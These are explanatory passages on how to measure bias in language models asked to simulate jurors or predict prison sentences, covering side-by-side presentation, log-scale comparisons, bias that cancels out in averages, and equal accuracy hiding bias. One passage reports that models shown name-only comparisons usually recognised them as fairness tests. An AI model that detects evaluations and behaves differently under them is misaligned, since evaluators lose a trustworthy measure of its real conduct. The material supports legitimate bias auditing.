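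Showing a model both defendants at once can make its bias look larger or smaller. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that three older models were more biased against African American English when they rated matching tweets together. But in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models always ranked applications as equal when only the names differed, and when asked about such comparisons, they usually described them as tests of fairness or bias. Because a juror sees one defendant, a test of simulated jurors should show the model only one. A court that uses a model to compare two co-defendants' files side by side has to audit that format as well.

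Three extra months add 15% to a 20-month prison sentence but only 2.5% to a ten-year one, so comparing sentences in months can be misleading. Hu and colleagues instead compared the logarithms of sentences, which measures proportional change. An average can also hide bias that runs in both directions. Suppose that changing a burglar's sex adds six months in 20 of 100 cases and removes six months in another 20. The average effect is zero, although sex appears to have altered 40 sentences. Running the identical prompt twice shows how many of those sentences would have changed even if the burglar's sex had stayed the same.

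A model can be equally accurate for men and women and still be severely biased. In a hypothetical example from Hu and colleagues, courts give men and women 150 months each, while a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women, an error of 50 months for both.
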